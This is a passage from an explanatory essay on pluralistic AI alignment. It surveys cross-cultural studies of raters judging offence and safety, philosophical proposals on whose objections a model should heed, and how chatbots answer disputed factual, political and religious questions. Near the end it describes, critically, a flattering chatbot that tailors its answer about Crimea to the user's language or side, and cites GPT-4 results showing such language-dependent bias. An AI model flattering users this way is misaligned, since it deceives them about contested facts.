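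Regions could differ much more over a single comment, such as one that asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups called it offensive, while most in Oceania, the Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. The split did not follow a simple divide between the West and everyone else.

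*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) covers hate instead of offence. Its dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 posts and 1,061 raters from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five raters from each country labelled every post as hate or not, and the majority label became that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between two countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

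To estimate how much of this disagreement came from nationality, the researchers drew two groups of five ratings at random from all 25 for each post, regardless of country, and compared the majority labels. These mixed groups agreed about 81% of the time, while pairs of countries agreed 78.8% of the time on average. Mixed groups therefore disagreed on roughly a fifth of the posts, and nationality added only about two percentage points of disagreement. Between Singapore and South Africa, it added seven points, far more than chance would explain. However, the team recruited the two countries' raters through different companies, which may account for part of the gap.

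Lee and colleagues also read 400 of the disputed posts and thought the most common reasons for disagreement were sarcasm and the raters' own views on divisive subjects. Both could cause disagreement about the founder sketch, because a foreign reader may see affectionate teasing where a citizen sees contempt. Local knowledge probably matters too, since raters from different countries agreed less about posts the team collected from Australian, British, Singaporean and South African sources than about posts from an older, mostly American dataset.

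*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) applied the method to chatbots. It asked 1,500 English speakers from many countries to rate model responses, and the participants included samples that match the British and American censuses. The project concentrated on value-laden subjects and cross-cultural controversies, gave raters no guidelines about what makes a response good, and linked every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. The ratings measure preference more than offence, since someone may mark an answer down for being dull.

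Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked more directly about safety. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. In one set, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations, but the researchers later excluded 19 raters for careless work. Raters answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and company policy. A "yes" to any question made the rating "unsafe", so a polite reply that took a political side could count as unsafe without offending anyone.

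The company's safety experts had also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the diverse crowd's majority on 34% of them. Most of these were conversations that only the experts called unsafe (30% of the total), and the rest were ones that only the crowd's majority called unsafe (4%). Part of the reason is probably that objections spread thinly across conversations seldom add up to a majority, even though a third of the crowd's individual ratings were "unsafe".

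### How a majority vote can hide a minority

Suppose the developer shows the founder sketch to 100 raters, 80 from group X and 20 from group Y. If the sketch offends 10% of the raters from X (8 people) and 90% of those from Y (18 people), only 26 of the 100 are offended. A majority vote therefore labels the sketch harmless, even though nearly everyone in Y objects.

The pooled rate also depends on whom the developer recruits. With 50 people from each group it would be 50%, and with 20 from X and 80 from Y it would be 74%, even though neither group's views had changed. Chance also matters more when the panel is small, and Aroyo and colleagues note that most rating tasks use only three to five people per item. If the developer picked five of the 100 people at random, there would be a 32% chance that none came from group Y, and only an 11% chance that most of the five were offended.

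The obvious remedy is to report each group separately, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 18 of 20 raters offended, the 95% confidence interval for group Y runs from about 70% to 97%, compared with about 5% to 19% for group X. If the developer repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the group's true rate. Twenty raters are therefore enough to show that the groups differ, but too few to show whether seven in ten members of Y are offended or almost all of them.

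Dividing the group further makes the estimates less certain. If the developer splits Y by age and gender into four sets of five, and four of the five young women are offended, the interval for young women runs from 38% to 96%. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that finer groups are informative only when they have enough respondents to support the estimate.

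Rastogi and colleagues found real cases of hidden minorities. They recruited 637 raters in 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity and showed them images from a set of 1,000, each with the prompt that produced it. To imitate an ordinary safety check, they repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores, and noted which images only one panel would flag. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the other panel passed.

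The group averages would have made these differences look trivial, and a developer that saw only the averages might have concluded that the choice of raters hardly mattered. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women and men, the figure was 0.55.

### Whose ratings the model learns from

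*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues) tested whether such differences affect a trained model. Its 1,095 participants, from Germany and the United States, each rated five replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

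The researchers then trained separate copies of seven open models, each copy on the same number of ratings from a single group. Copies trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic text than copies trained on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were higher for copies trained on ratings from liberals than from conservatives, and from White raters than from Black raters. These differences were only about three to five percentage points, and the method of combining conflicting ratings had a larger effect.

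These results do not show that White raters are better judges of emotion. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained copies, so "emotional awareness" here means a high score from that model. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but Black raters might see emotional awareness in replies that both the experts and GPT-4o-mini would score low. A fairer test would ask members of each group to judge all the copies.

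### Disagreement within groups

People in the same group often disagree with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores within groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. In the 21-country data, Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5% of the variation in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region.

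Later work also suggests that demographics explain little of why raters disagree. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a statistical model of harm ratings for AI-generated images. Age, gender, birthplace, topic and the choice of image generator together explained about 4% of the variation. Adding the individual rater and image raised this to 52%. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between raters.

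The exact shares depend on the material being rated. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism labels, 92% of the variation came from differences between tweets. Raters will mostly agree if most tweets are clearly sexist or clearly innocent, whereas Davani and colleagues deliberately chose comments that divide people.

Nations can also differ greatly on one item even when the average effect is small. If two nations react identically to 99 comments and in opposite ways to a joke about a founder, nationality will explain very little of the variation across all 100, even though it strongly predicts reactions to the joke. The developer therefore needs ratings of the founder sketch itself, from people in the founder's country and elsewhere.

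Even a large gap between groups does not show what any one member thinks. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, warns against inferring a person's view from their group's, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. In the worked example, two of the 20 people in group Y are not offended, so a chatbot that assumed everyone in the group was offended would be wrong about those two.

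Nationality is a particularly poor stand-in for values. Davani and colleagues found that people who scored one point above their country's average for concern about others' suffering gave offence scores 0.14 points higher, while the country's average had no significant effect. Countries also contain communities with different histories, and Lee and colleagues suggest comparing Singapore's ethnic groups instead of treating its citizens as one culture.

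Ethnic categories can mislead in the same way. In the study of sexism, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White raters, but only 0.06 times as high for raters from Africa as for those from the baseline region. Multiplying these ratios, a Black rater from Africa would have about a third of the odds of a White rater from the baseline region under that model, although the ethnic effect alone suggests higher odds. Demographic categories are still useful for checking whom a panel has left out, but they are a weak basis for predicting what those people would say.

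### People the studies miss

Most of these raters are people who do paid tasks online, often in English. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well, and had trouble finding older participants. In sub-Saharan Africa, 53 of the 530 raters were 50 or older. An elderly citizen who reads only the national language may be especially attached to the founder, but could not have entered the study. Matching a sample to the census corrects the mix of ages and ethnic groups, but not the differences between people who volunteer for such work and people who don't.

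Researchers sometimes cannot tell whether a result reflects a country's norms or the people sampled. Chinese raters gave an average offence score below 0.6, by far the lowest. Over two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, compared with under half in every other country. Davani and colleagues say local norms or this unusual pool could explain the score. They repeated the regional comparison without China, and the differences between regions remained.

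Quality checks can also remove sincere opinions. Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. These checks are sensible, but a rater with very strict standards might honestly find all 350 conversations unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that they need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from error.

Language models might be able to fill the gaps at low cost. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) relabelled prompts from DICES by type of risk and added some model-written ones. They gave three language models each prompt with a demographic profile, such as a young, college-educated Asian woman, and asked how unsafe the prompt was. Each group's average score was within 0.06 of the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that safety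 evaluation of this kind can be "scalable and demographically robust".

No new human raters took part, so the small differences show that the models reacted similarly to different profiles, but they don't show that people of different backgrounds agree. The models also gave slightly higher risk scores with male profiles than with female ones, whereas the women in Rastogi and colleagues' study saw more harm than the men. This comparison is loose because the instructions did not say whether the profile described the person asking or the person judging. The benchmark's size may also mislead, because its 43,050 entries exactly match the number of rows in the smaller DICES set, which cover only 350 distinct conversations.

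Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Google model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would, then compared its scores with that group's real ratings. The correlation was about 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Without the demographic details, it was close to zero. A larger model might do better, but a developer would need human ratings to find out.

### What a reported reaction can show

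Even a perfect sample of raters would capture only one kind of reaction. Half of Davani and colleagues' raters finished in 13 minutes or less, spending about 20 seconds or less on each comment. Such quick reactions are close to what Simpson calls raw offence. A quick, private rating could miss most of the anger that builds over days of news coverage, or record offence that would have faded by the evening.

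A reported reaction also doesn't prove harm, even when the question uses that word, because people can be upset by something that doesn't harm them or fail to notice something that does. To establish harm, researchers would need evidence of consequences, such as readers of the sketch later treating the founder's compatriots worse.

Davani and colleagues do not regard any culture's labels in their data as more correct than another's. They add that even if a group is more likely to find content offensive, this does not necessarily mean that moderation rules should differ for that group.

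## Deciding which objections a model should heed

Suppose a careful survey finds that the founder sketch offends 90% of his compatriots and 10% of people elsewhere. The developer knows how many people object, but not whether the chatbot should stop writing such sketches. Gabriel gives several reasons not to settle this by counting objections. Some preferences are about how other people behave, such as a citizen's wish that no foreigner laugh at the founder, and a system that counts these automatically can restrict other people's freedom. Some preferences are malicious. Others are adaptive, meaning that people have lowered their hopes to fit their circumstances. Citizens who grew up where satire was a crime may not miss it, but that is poor evidence that they would gain nothing from it.

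The developer therefore needs a standard for deciding which objections the model should heed. Researchers have proposed several, but they disagree about whether the standard should come from agreement between people or from something that holds regardless of what people think.

### Principles that opponents could share

Gabriel looks for fair principles instead of trying to identify the true morality, because a system built on one group's morality would impose it on everyone else. Free and equal people should be able to accept these principles while keeping their other beliefs.

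People might already agree on some such principles. Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people endorse the same principle for different religious or philosophical reasons. A developer could look for such a consensus within each country, but Gabriel doubts that this is enough, because an oppressive practice can have wide support, decent groups with different moral assumptions still come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide at national borders as the internet. The founder sketch shows the difficulty with borders, since the chatbot wrote it under the norms of a country where it was acceptable, and newspapers in another country reprinted it.

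Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is human rights, which people have justified from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Freedom of expression is a recognised human right, and no matching right protects people from seeing their heroes mocked, so human rights seem to favour the user. But they mainly govern how states treat individuals, and Gabriel says it is unclear how they translate into guidance for an AI system. A chatbot probably doesn't violate the user's rights by declining to write the sketch, though a government would by jailing the user for it.

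Codes of AI ethics give even less guidance. Gabriel cites a review of 84 such documents, which converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed deeply over what the principles meant. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The user and the minister could both sign a code committing them to respect human dignity and still disagree about whether a joke can harm a dead man's dignity.

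Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be the user, a citizen who reveres the founder, or a dissident jailed by the founder's successors. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to rule out actions that benefit nobody, which would exclude the unrequested insult in the pupil's summary. They might also give priority to whoever is worst off (the maximin rule), which would favour allowing the requested sketch if the dissident has the most to lose. But someone who thinks mocking a revered figure is a grave injury would compare the losses differently, and the veil provides no way to weigh them.

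*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Those who did not know their own position chose principles that prioritised the worst-off more often than those who did, and were more likely to stand by their choice on reflection. Thinking about fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk. The result is encouraging for questions about who should benefit from AI, but less informative about sacrilege, because devout participants would still know their own religion.

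If people disagree on principles, they could vote on them after public debate. Gabriel thinks this could give the principles legitimacy, since people would actually have endorsed them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to involve the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 people, chosen to be demographically representative, to draft principles for a chatbot. The model trained on them showed less bias than before and did equally well on standard benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its published rules where the public disagreed with them. It rejected other proposals as too risky, including one for custom political content. Unlike in a vote, the company kept the final decision.

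### Claims instead of preferences

Gabriel and Keeling develop the idea of fair principles further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that intent alignment and the "helpful, honest and harmless" definition are incomplete and rest on the wrong kind of justification. In a talk on the argument, Gabriel said that neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about value. Gabriel and Keeling would align AI with principles that come from fair processes and can vary with context, an approach their subtitle calls "the fair treatment of claims".

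A claim, on a natural reading, is a demand backed by a reason that other people should recognise, so wanting something is not enough. The user can claim the freedom to ridicule powerful people, and the citizens can claim that a widely used product should not treat them as inferior. The demand that the founder's reputation stay spotless is weaker, because it is hard to name a living person who loses something they are owed when he is mocked. The developer could therefore accept part of the country's complaint and remove the line that calls the founder's people sheep, while still allowing jokes about his vanity.

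Claims can also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from AI-Humanity, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends adding randomness to some algorithmic decisions. A lottery makes sense when two patients need one machine, since each gets a chance, but it suits the sketch badly. If the chatbot agreed to write the sketch a quarter of the time, a user who asked ten times would have a 94% chance of getting it. The developer could show partial respect for the citizens' claim in better ways, such as never volunteering the sketch to people who did not ask for comedy.

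Schuster and Kilov (2025) set a more demanding condition in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. They would welcome AI that distributes costs and benefits across society only if everyone it may affect has good reason to accept its outputs. They argue that current methods, including RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles, fail this test where moral disagreement is reasonable. MINT's summary of the paper distinguishes two failures, both of which would apply if a majority of raters approved the founder sketch. Their approval would not be good grounds for thinking the sketch acceptable, and it would not give them political authority over anyone else.

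The condition may be impossible to meet if it applies to each output separately, because the minister has reasons to reject the sketch and the user has reasons to reject a refusal. It is more workable if people only need good reason to accept the rule behind the output. A citizen who hates the sketch might still accept a rule that lets people request political satire, because it also protects her jokes about other countries' leaders.

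### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, in *Beyond preferences in AI alignment* (2025), question whether RLHF measures preferences at all. As Laukkonen and colleagues explain the argument, raters judge whether an answer meets standards for an assistant's role, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than report what they personally want, all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should make this explicit by aligning each system with standards that suit its social role, negotiated by the people with a stake in that role. Preferences would remain useful evidence about people's values and reasons, but would no longer be the target of alignment.

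A tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching, so it should explain the founder's career to a pupil without sneering or leaving out the massacre. A mediator between the founder's country and its neighbour has to be impartial, so it should not write the sketch for either side. A comedy-writing assistant can write it. Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness leads to similar verdicts, but it relies on the norms a community already enforces, whereas negotiation lets people reject a norm they have followed only out of fear.

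This is harder for a general chatbot, which may be a tutor and a comedian within the same hour. It can often infer its role from the request, but the role does not determine who has a stake in it. Comedians and their audiences could agree on permissive rules for satire without consulting any of the people they make fun of. If the founder's compatriots join the negotiation, the parties will disagree again, but over a narrower question than what humanity values.

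### A floor that preferences cannot override

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, even when combined fairly. They point out that large populations hold views that AI companies publicly reject. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex acts. A model that reflected local opinion would have to endorse such views in many places.

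Kazeev and Phan propose four minimum requirements. Competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, is the objective. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how the model may pursue it, so a model may not be less honest to get better results. For example, it may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits to keep a patient taking it, even if the lie would improve the patient's health. When no answer meets all the constraints, the model declines.

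Pluralism applies above the floor. Some adaptations are superficial, such as following local etiquette or date formats. Others are more substantial, such as giving different career advice to people who put family first and people who put their own ambitions first. Kazeev and Phan allow a model to adapt to a value if no external benchmark shows that one side is right and neither side falls below the floor.

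Under the proposal, if the evidence establishes that the founder ordered the massacre, the chatbot may not deny it, however many citizens take offence. If the country's law forbids discussing the subject, Kazeev and Phan would accept silence. The developer should read the law as narrowly as it can and, where this is legal, tell users that a law affected the answer. If the law instead required the chatbot to say that there was no massacre, the developer would have to violate the floor, which rules out false statements, or leave the market.

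The floor gives much less guidance on jokes. A comic scene in which the founder gets lost can be honest, because it isn't a claim that he really did, and a competent comedy writer would make it funny. No external benchmark shows whether reverence or irreverence is correct. But the line about sheep also passes. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs, yet none of the four requirements is a duty to respect people.

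Kazeev and Phan's test also seems to let through some values that they want to exclude. They say beliefs about gender roles don't belong in the floor because they have no external benchmark, but lacking a benchmark is also what qualifies a value for pluralism above the floor. Advice that wives should obey their husbands could therefore pass in a country where the law permits it, unless the advice relies on a false claim or defeats the user's own purpose. Kazeev and Phan could reply that such advice is incompetent because it leads to bad outcomes. But they also say that the user's goal determines which outcomes count, and a husband's goal in asking for the advice may be his wife's obedience.

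Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that their floor is the product of one culture, "a Western post-Enlightenment bundle". They grant that any defence they offer comes from within a tradition, but reply that each requirement is judged against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They add that accurate information and predictable rules help with almost any goal, so people with very different goals have reason to want them.

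This is a good reply for accuracy. A belief can originate in one culture and still be true everywhere, and the founder's admirers need reliable medical facts as much as his critics do. Honesty is more contestable, because many people think a kind lie is sometimes right, while Kazeev and Phan rule it out completely for AI. They also concede that how strictly a developer enforces honesty and lawfulness depends on what the surrounding society will tolerate. Culture therefore affects the minimum standard in practice, though they insist it does not affect what counts as an improvement.

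Even a standard of accuracy needs people to apply it. Kazeev and Phan would check accuracy with forecasting scores and tests of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Forecasting scores can't be used for a massacre that happened eighty years ago, so someone has to determine the correct answers from the archives. That does not make the answers a matter of opinion, but the founder's country can reasonably ask who determined them and what evidence they used.

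### Helping users weigh conflicting values

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think a floor is necessary but does not define what a good system would do. They use "positive alignment" for AI that stays safe and also supports human flourishing, in ways that people and communities choose for themselves. Since people disagree about what a good life is, they propose "value-pluralistic scaffolding", meaning systems that can represent several conceptions of the good and reason about the trade-offs between them.

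Such a chatbot might ask who will see the founder sketch. If the user planned to post it, the chatbot could mention that many people in the country would take a joke about the founder as contempt for them, and offer a version that mocks his policies but not his people. The user would still decide. A chatbot that simply wrote or refused the sketch would overlook that the user may not know how it will sound abroad and may not want to hurt anyone.

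But a user who wanted a quick laugh may find this patronising. Laukkonen and colleagues take this danger seriously and distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that someone else has set for the user. They leave open when a system may resist a user's request for the sake of the user's long-term good. For a comic sketch, one short remark before posting seems defensible, but a lecture every time a joke mentions a politician does not. Scaffolding also cannot settle what to do when a fully informed user still wants the cruellest version.

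Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that no system can take a "view from nowhere" and that many people will find any choice of values less than ideal or even harmful. Like Leibo and colleagues, they would let communities set their own rules on top of adaptable models, and add that communities should be free to leave arrangements they dislike. This works well for a forum that wants no jokes about the founder on its own pages, but it does not help the forum's members when another community's chatbot writes such a joke.

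### Whether fair procedures can produce intolerant rules

If the people of the founder's country debated the matter openly and voted to make the chatbot report anyone who mocked him, the procedure might be fair, but the result would still be oppressive. Kazeev and Phan raise this objection to negotiated standards in general, since a procedure can endorse intolerant values when the parties hold them. They also distinguish whether a process is legitimate from whether the norms it produces are good, because majorities have often chosen to exclude people.

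In the 2020 paper, Gabriel says that technologies may need built-in limits on oppressive practices, even those a society widely supports. In a later essay on justice for AI, Gabriel argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply, AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and produce fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. A rule that turned the chatbot into an informer would fail the requirement to support rights however people adopted it, including by vote.

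This reply works, but it no longer relies on the procedure alone, because some rights come first and limit what people can decide. The parties to a negotiation may disagree about those rights too, so someone must defend them with arguments that do not depend on the vote. A whole society can also be wrong without noticing. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) mentions the philosopher Allen Buchanan's suggestion that certain institutions and practices reduce the risk of systematic moral error. A free press is a plausible example, and the founder's successors would have reason to close it.

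Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They therefore also need a procedure for deciding which challenges succeed, so in practice they differ less from Gabriel than it first appears. Both would limit what a majority can demand, but Gabriel's limits mostly protect people, while theirs mostly protect the truth of what a model says and the even application of rules. The founder case needs both kinds of limit, because a ban on denying the massacre does not protect the dissident from an informer.

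### Who speaks for a nation

A fair procedure also needs participants, and "the founder's country objects" may refer to different people, such as the government or its citizens. The minister demanded an apology, but Gabriel denies that "whoever happens to govern a territory" automatically has the right to decide how people use AI there. The minister can tell the developer what the law says but is a poor source on what citizens feel, especially if the government jails people who disagree.

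Surveys of the majority are better evidence of how people feel. But the majority cannot give up a dissident's freedom to criticise the government or forgive the massacre on behalf of the victims' families. Emigrants can often speak more freely than people at home, but they are an unusual group, since some left because they hated the regime and others cherish a country they remember from childhood. Dissidents know the harm censorship does, but they may be few, and a developer that listened only to them could wrongly conclude that nobody sincerely loves the founder.

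Gabriel asks whether individuals or states should be represented in decisions about AI, and leaves the question open. The choice can change the result. Suppose the founder's country, with 120 million people, wants to ban chatbots from mocking the founder, and two neighbours, with 30 million people each, oppose the ban. If everyone votes with their own country, the ban wins by 120 million to 60 million when each person has a vote, but loses by two to one when each state has a vote. Because the example assumes that everyone votes with their country, neither count shows disagreement within countries.

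Treating objections as claims partly solves the problem, because the developer can ask what an objector stands to lose and whether the reason is a good one without having to identify the nation's true representative. An argument that the sketch encourages violence against emigrants deserves investigation whether it comes from a minister or a student. The speaker's position matters more in deciding who may agree to a compromise, because an agreement between the developer and the minister does not bind the people whom the minister ignores.

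### From pluralism to tolerance

Value pluralism does not by itself require tolerance. If there are many genuine values and no common measure, nobody can show that their own ranking is the only correct one. To conclude that nobody should force their ranking on others, we also need the premise that people may impose a ranking only if they can show that it is correct. Berlin's thesis about values does not include that premise. A ruler could agree that liberty and reverence are both genuine values and that no value always takes priority, and still choose reverence for the whole country.

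A pluralist can still criticise this ruler. The ruler has to admit that a ban on mocking the founder destroys something valuable, and that the satirists care about something valuable. This gives the ruler a reason to hesitate and look for milder measures, but it does not prove that the ban is wrong.

The proposals for AI supply the missing premise in different ways. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. Laukkonen and colleagues say that AI should rest on values that support liberty and pluralism, or at least leave room for both. They accept that this is a choice that does not follow from the variety of human values, and they note that some political traditions rank stability or institutional authority higher. A developer that allows the founder sketch should defend tolerance directly, for example by pointing out that citizens who dislike the sketch can refuse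 to read it, while satirists have no comparable way to avoid a ban.

Kazeev and Phan cite Berlin's view that fundamental values are often incommensurable to argue that regulators cannot rank them neutrally. Yet their own floor ranks honesty above comfort in every case. They could defend this as a rule for machines that talk to billions of people, not a theory of what matters most in life. That defence is sensible, but it rests on the likely consequences of letting such machines lie.

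### Applying an agreed principle

Suppose all the parties accept the principles that the chatbot should allow political satire and should not demean national groups. One rater approves the founder sketch as satire, another rejects it as demeaning to the country, and both have followed the principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles seldom determine how to apply them in a particular case, so alignment always involves interpretation. The paper cites evidence that in a substantial share of preference training data, the principles either conflict or do not favour any answer.

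*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters in this position to judges, who also have to apply abstract rules to hard cases. Judges usually have to give reasons, and other courts can overrule them, whereas raters have wide discretion that hardly anyone examines. The paper warns that, as a result, a list of good principles can give a false impression of ethical compliance. It proposes ways to measure how raters rank principles in practice and applies them to two existing datasets.

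A developer could use such measurements to check whether its raters nearly always put satire above respect, or do so only when the target is foreign. If the raters are stricter about jokes that target their own country's founder, the chatbot may learn an unwritten double standard. Razeghi adds that checking a fixed set of stored answers can miss such failures, because a deployed model's answers may be distributed differently. The developer should therefore ask the deployed chatbot for sketches about many countries' founders and compare them.

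## Answering questions that groups or nations dispute

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the founder of the country she lives in ordered a massacre. Whatever the chatbot answers, some people will object. How it should reply depends on what people disagree about, and one question can involve several disagreements.

### Four kinds of dispute

An empirical dispute is about facts. Whether the founder gave the order is an empirical question, however angry it makes people, because documents, graves and witnesses could in principle settle it. National pride can also cause disputes over less grim facts, such as who deserves credit for an invention that several countries claim.

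An evaluative dispute is about whether something was good, right or justified. Two historians could agree on every fact about the founder's life and still disagree about whether he was a great man. But some evaluative questions are not open to reasonable disagreement. Few people who accept that soldiers killed unarmed villagers on his orders would defend the killing, so most public disputes about the massacre concern the facts.

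Disputes over legal or political status, such as which state a territory belongs to, involve some plain facts, including whose police patrol the streets and which governments recognise which claim. They also raise a legal question about who has the right to govern, and often a moral question about who should.

In a religious dispute, people disagree about a claim of faith. Suppose some citizens believe that God chose the founder to lead them. Believers and unbelievers have no agreed method for settling whether this is true, although they could use ordinary evidence to find out when his followers first made the claim.

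Models can do some of this sorting themselves. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 separate questions that facts or rules can answer from questions that depend on values, and set aside those with too little context to classify. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.82. That is good enough to filter a dataset, but a chatbot with the same error rate would often treat a factual question as a matter of opinion, or the reverse.

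### Four ways to answer

The chatbot can state the evidence and draw a conclusion, attribute each view to the people who hold it, decline to answer, or ask what the user needs. The table shows which approach usually suits each dispute.

| Dispute | Example | Usual best answer | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Did the founder order the massacre? | State the evidence, conclude, and say how certain the conclusion is | Treating a weak case and a strong one as equals |
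| Evaluative | Was he a great man? | Attribute the main views and give the best reasons for each | Praising him to admirers and condemning him to critics |
| Legal or political status | Which country does the border province belong to? | Say who controls it and who recognises which claim, then attribute the arguments | Naming whichever country the user seems to come from |
| Religious | Did God choose him? | Attribute the belief, or explain it from within the tradition | Presenting a doctrine, or its denial, as established fact |

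Attributing each view to the people who hold it can create false balance when the evidence strongly favors one side. For example, "Some historians say the founder ordered the massacre, and others deny it" could be true but misleading if the first group has the signed order and the second has only a school textbook. The chatbot can avoid this by reporting the denial along with the reasons for it and how strong those reasons are.

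Evasion is harder to defend than openly declining to answer. A chatbot that replies only that disputed events "remain sensitive" has told the user nothing about them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty. But a chatbot can reasonably decline to say how it would vote, as many professionals who deal with the public do, provided it still supplies the facts a voter might want.

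The constitution also says a model may answer "within a framework whose presumption is clear from context", which is useful for religious questions. In the document's own example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the user can ask that separately. Likewise, a chatbot can explain what the founder's devotees believe about his birth without adding a disclaimer to every sentence. But if the user asks whether the story is true, that question falls outside the framework.

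Asking what the user needs makes sense when the purpose would change the answer. Someone who wants to know which country the border province is in may be addressing a parcel, applying for a visa or revising for an exam. The chatbot should not ask in order to find out which side the user is on and then agree with that side. That would be flattery, which can be hard to notice because each user sees only the answer they were given.

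### One territorial question, answered badly and well

Crimea is a real case in which control and recognition differ. As Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) write in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014 and has controlled it since, but it is internationally considered part of Ukraine. Most of its people are ethnic Russians.

Suppose a user asks, "Which country does Crimea belong to?" A flattering chatbot would answer "Russia" to someone writing in Russian and "Ukraine" to someone writing in Ukrainian. An evasive one would say that the topic is complex and that there are many perspectives. Another bad answer is "Russia says it is Russian, Ukraine says it is Ukrainian, and both have their reasons", which omits the fact that most states take Ukraine's side. A better answer would be:

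> Most countries recognise Crimea as part of Ukraine, but Russia annexed it in 2014 and has controlled it since. Russia bases its claim on historical ties, while Ukraine points to its internationally recognised borders. If you need this for something practical, such as travel or an official form, it would help to know what it is for, because the answer may depend on who controls the territory.

This reply would still annoy some Russian readers, who could complain that it puts recognition before control but could not point to a false sentence in it. The chatbot should give substantively the same answer in every language.

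The chatbot can consistently count governments here after refusing to count believers in the case of the massacre, because recognition by other states is part of what gives a territory its political status and is relevant to its legal status. The number of people who deny a massacre has no effect on whether it happened. Where states are evenly divided or mostly silent, recognition doesn't settle the question, and the chatbot should say so instead of picking a side.

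### Answers that change with the language

Li and colleagues tested whether models give the same answer about a disputed territory in different languages. Their dataset, BorderLines, covers 251 current land disputes from a Wikipedia list. For each territory, they wrote a multiple-choice question that named the claimants, then translated it into the claimants' main languages. This produced 726 questions in 49 languages, including English versions for comparison.

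For the 161 territories with one known controller, researchers checked how often a model named the controlling country. GPT-4 did so 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. The researchers measured bias as the gap between these rates divided by the lower rate, which gives about 22%. A model whose answers didn't depend on the language would score zero.

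The bias rose to about 34% when the instructions required GPT-4 to begin its answer "As a citizen of" the claimant country, and fell to about 10% when they required it to begin "As a UN peacekeeper".

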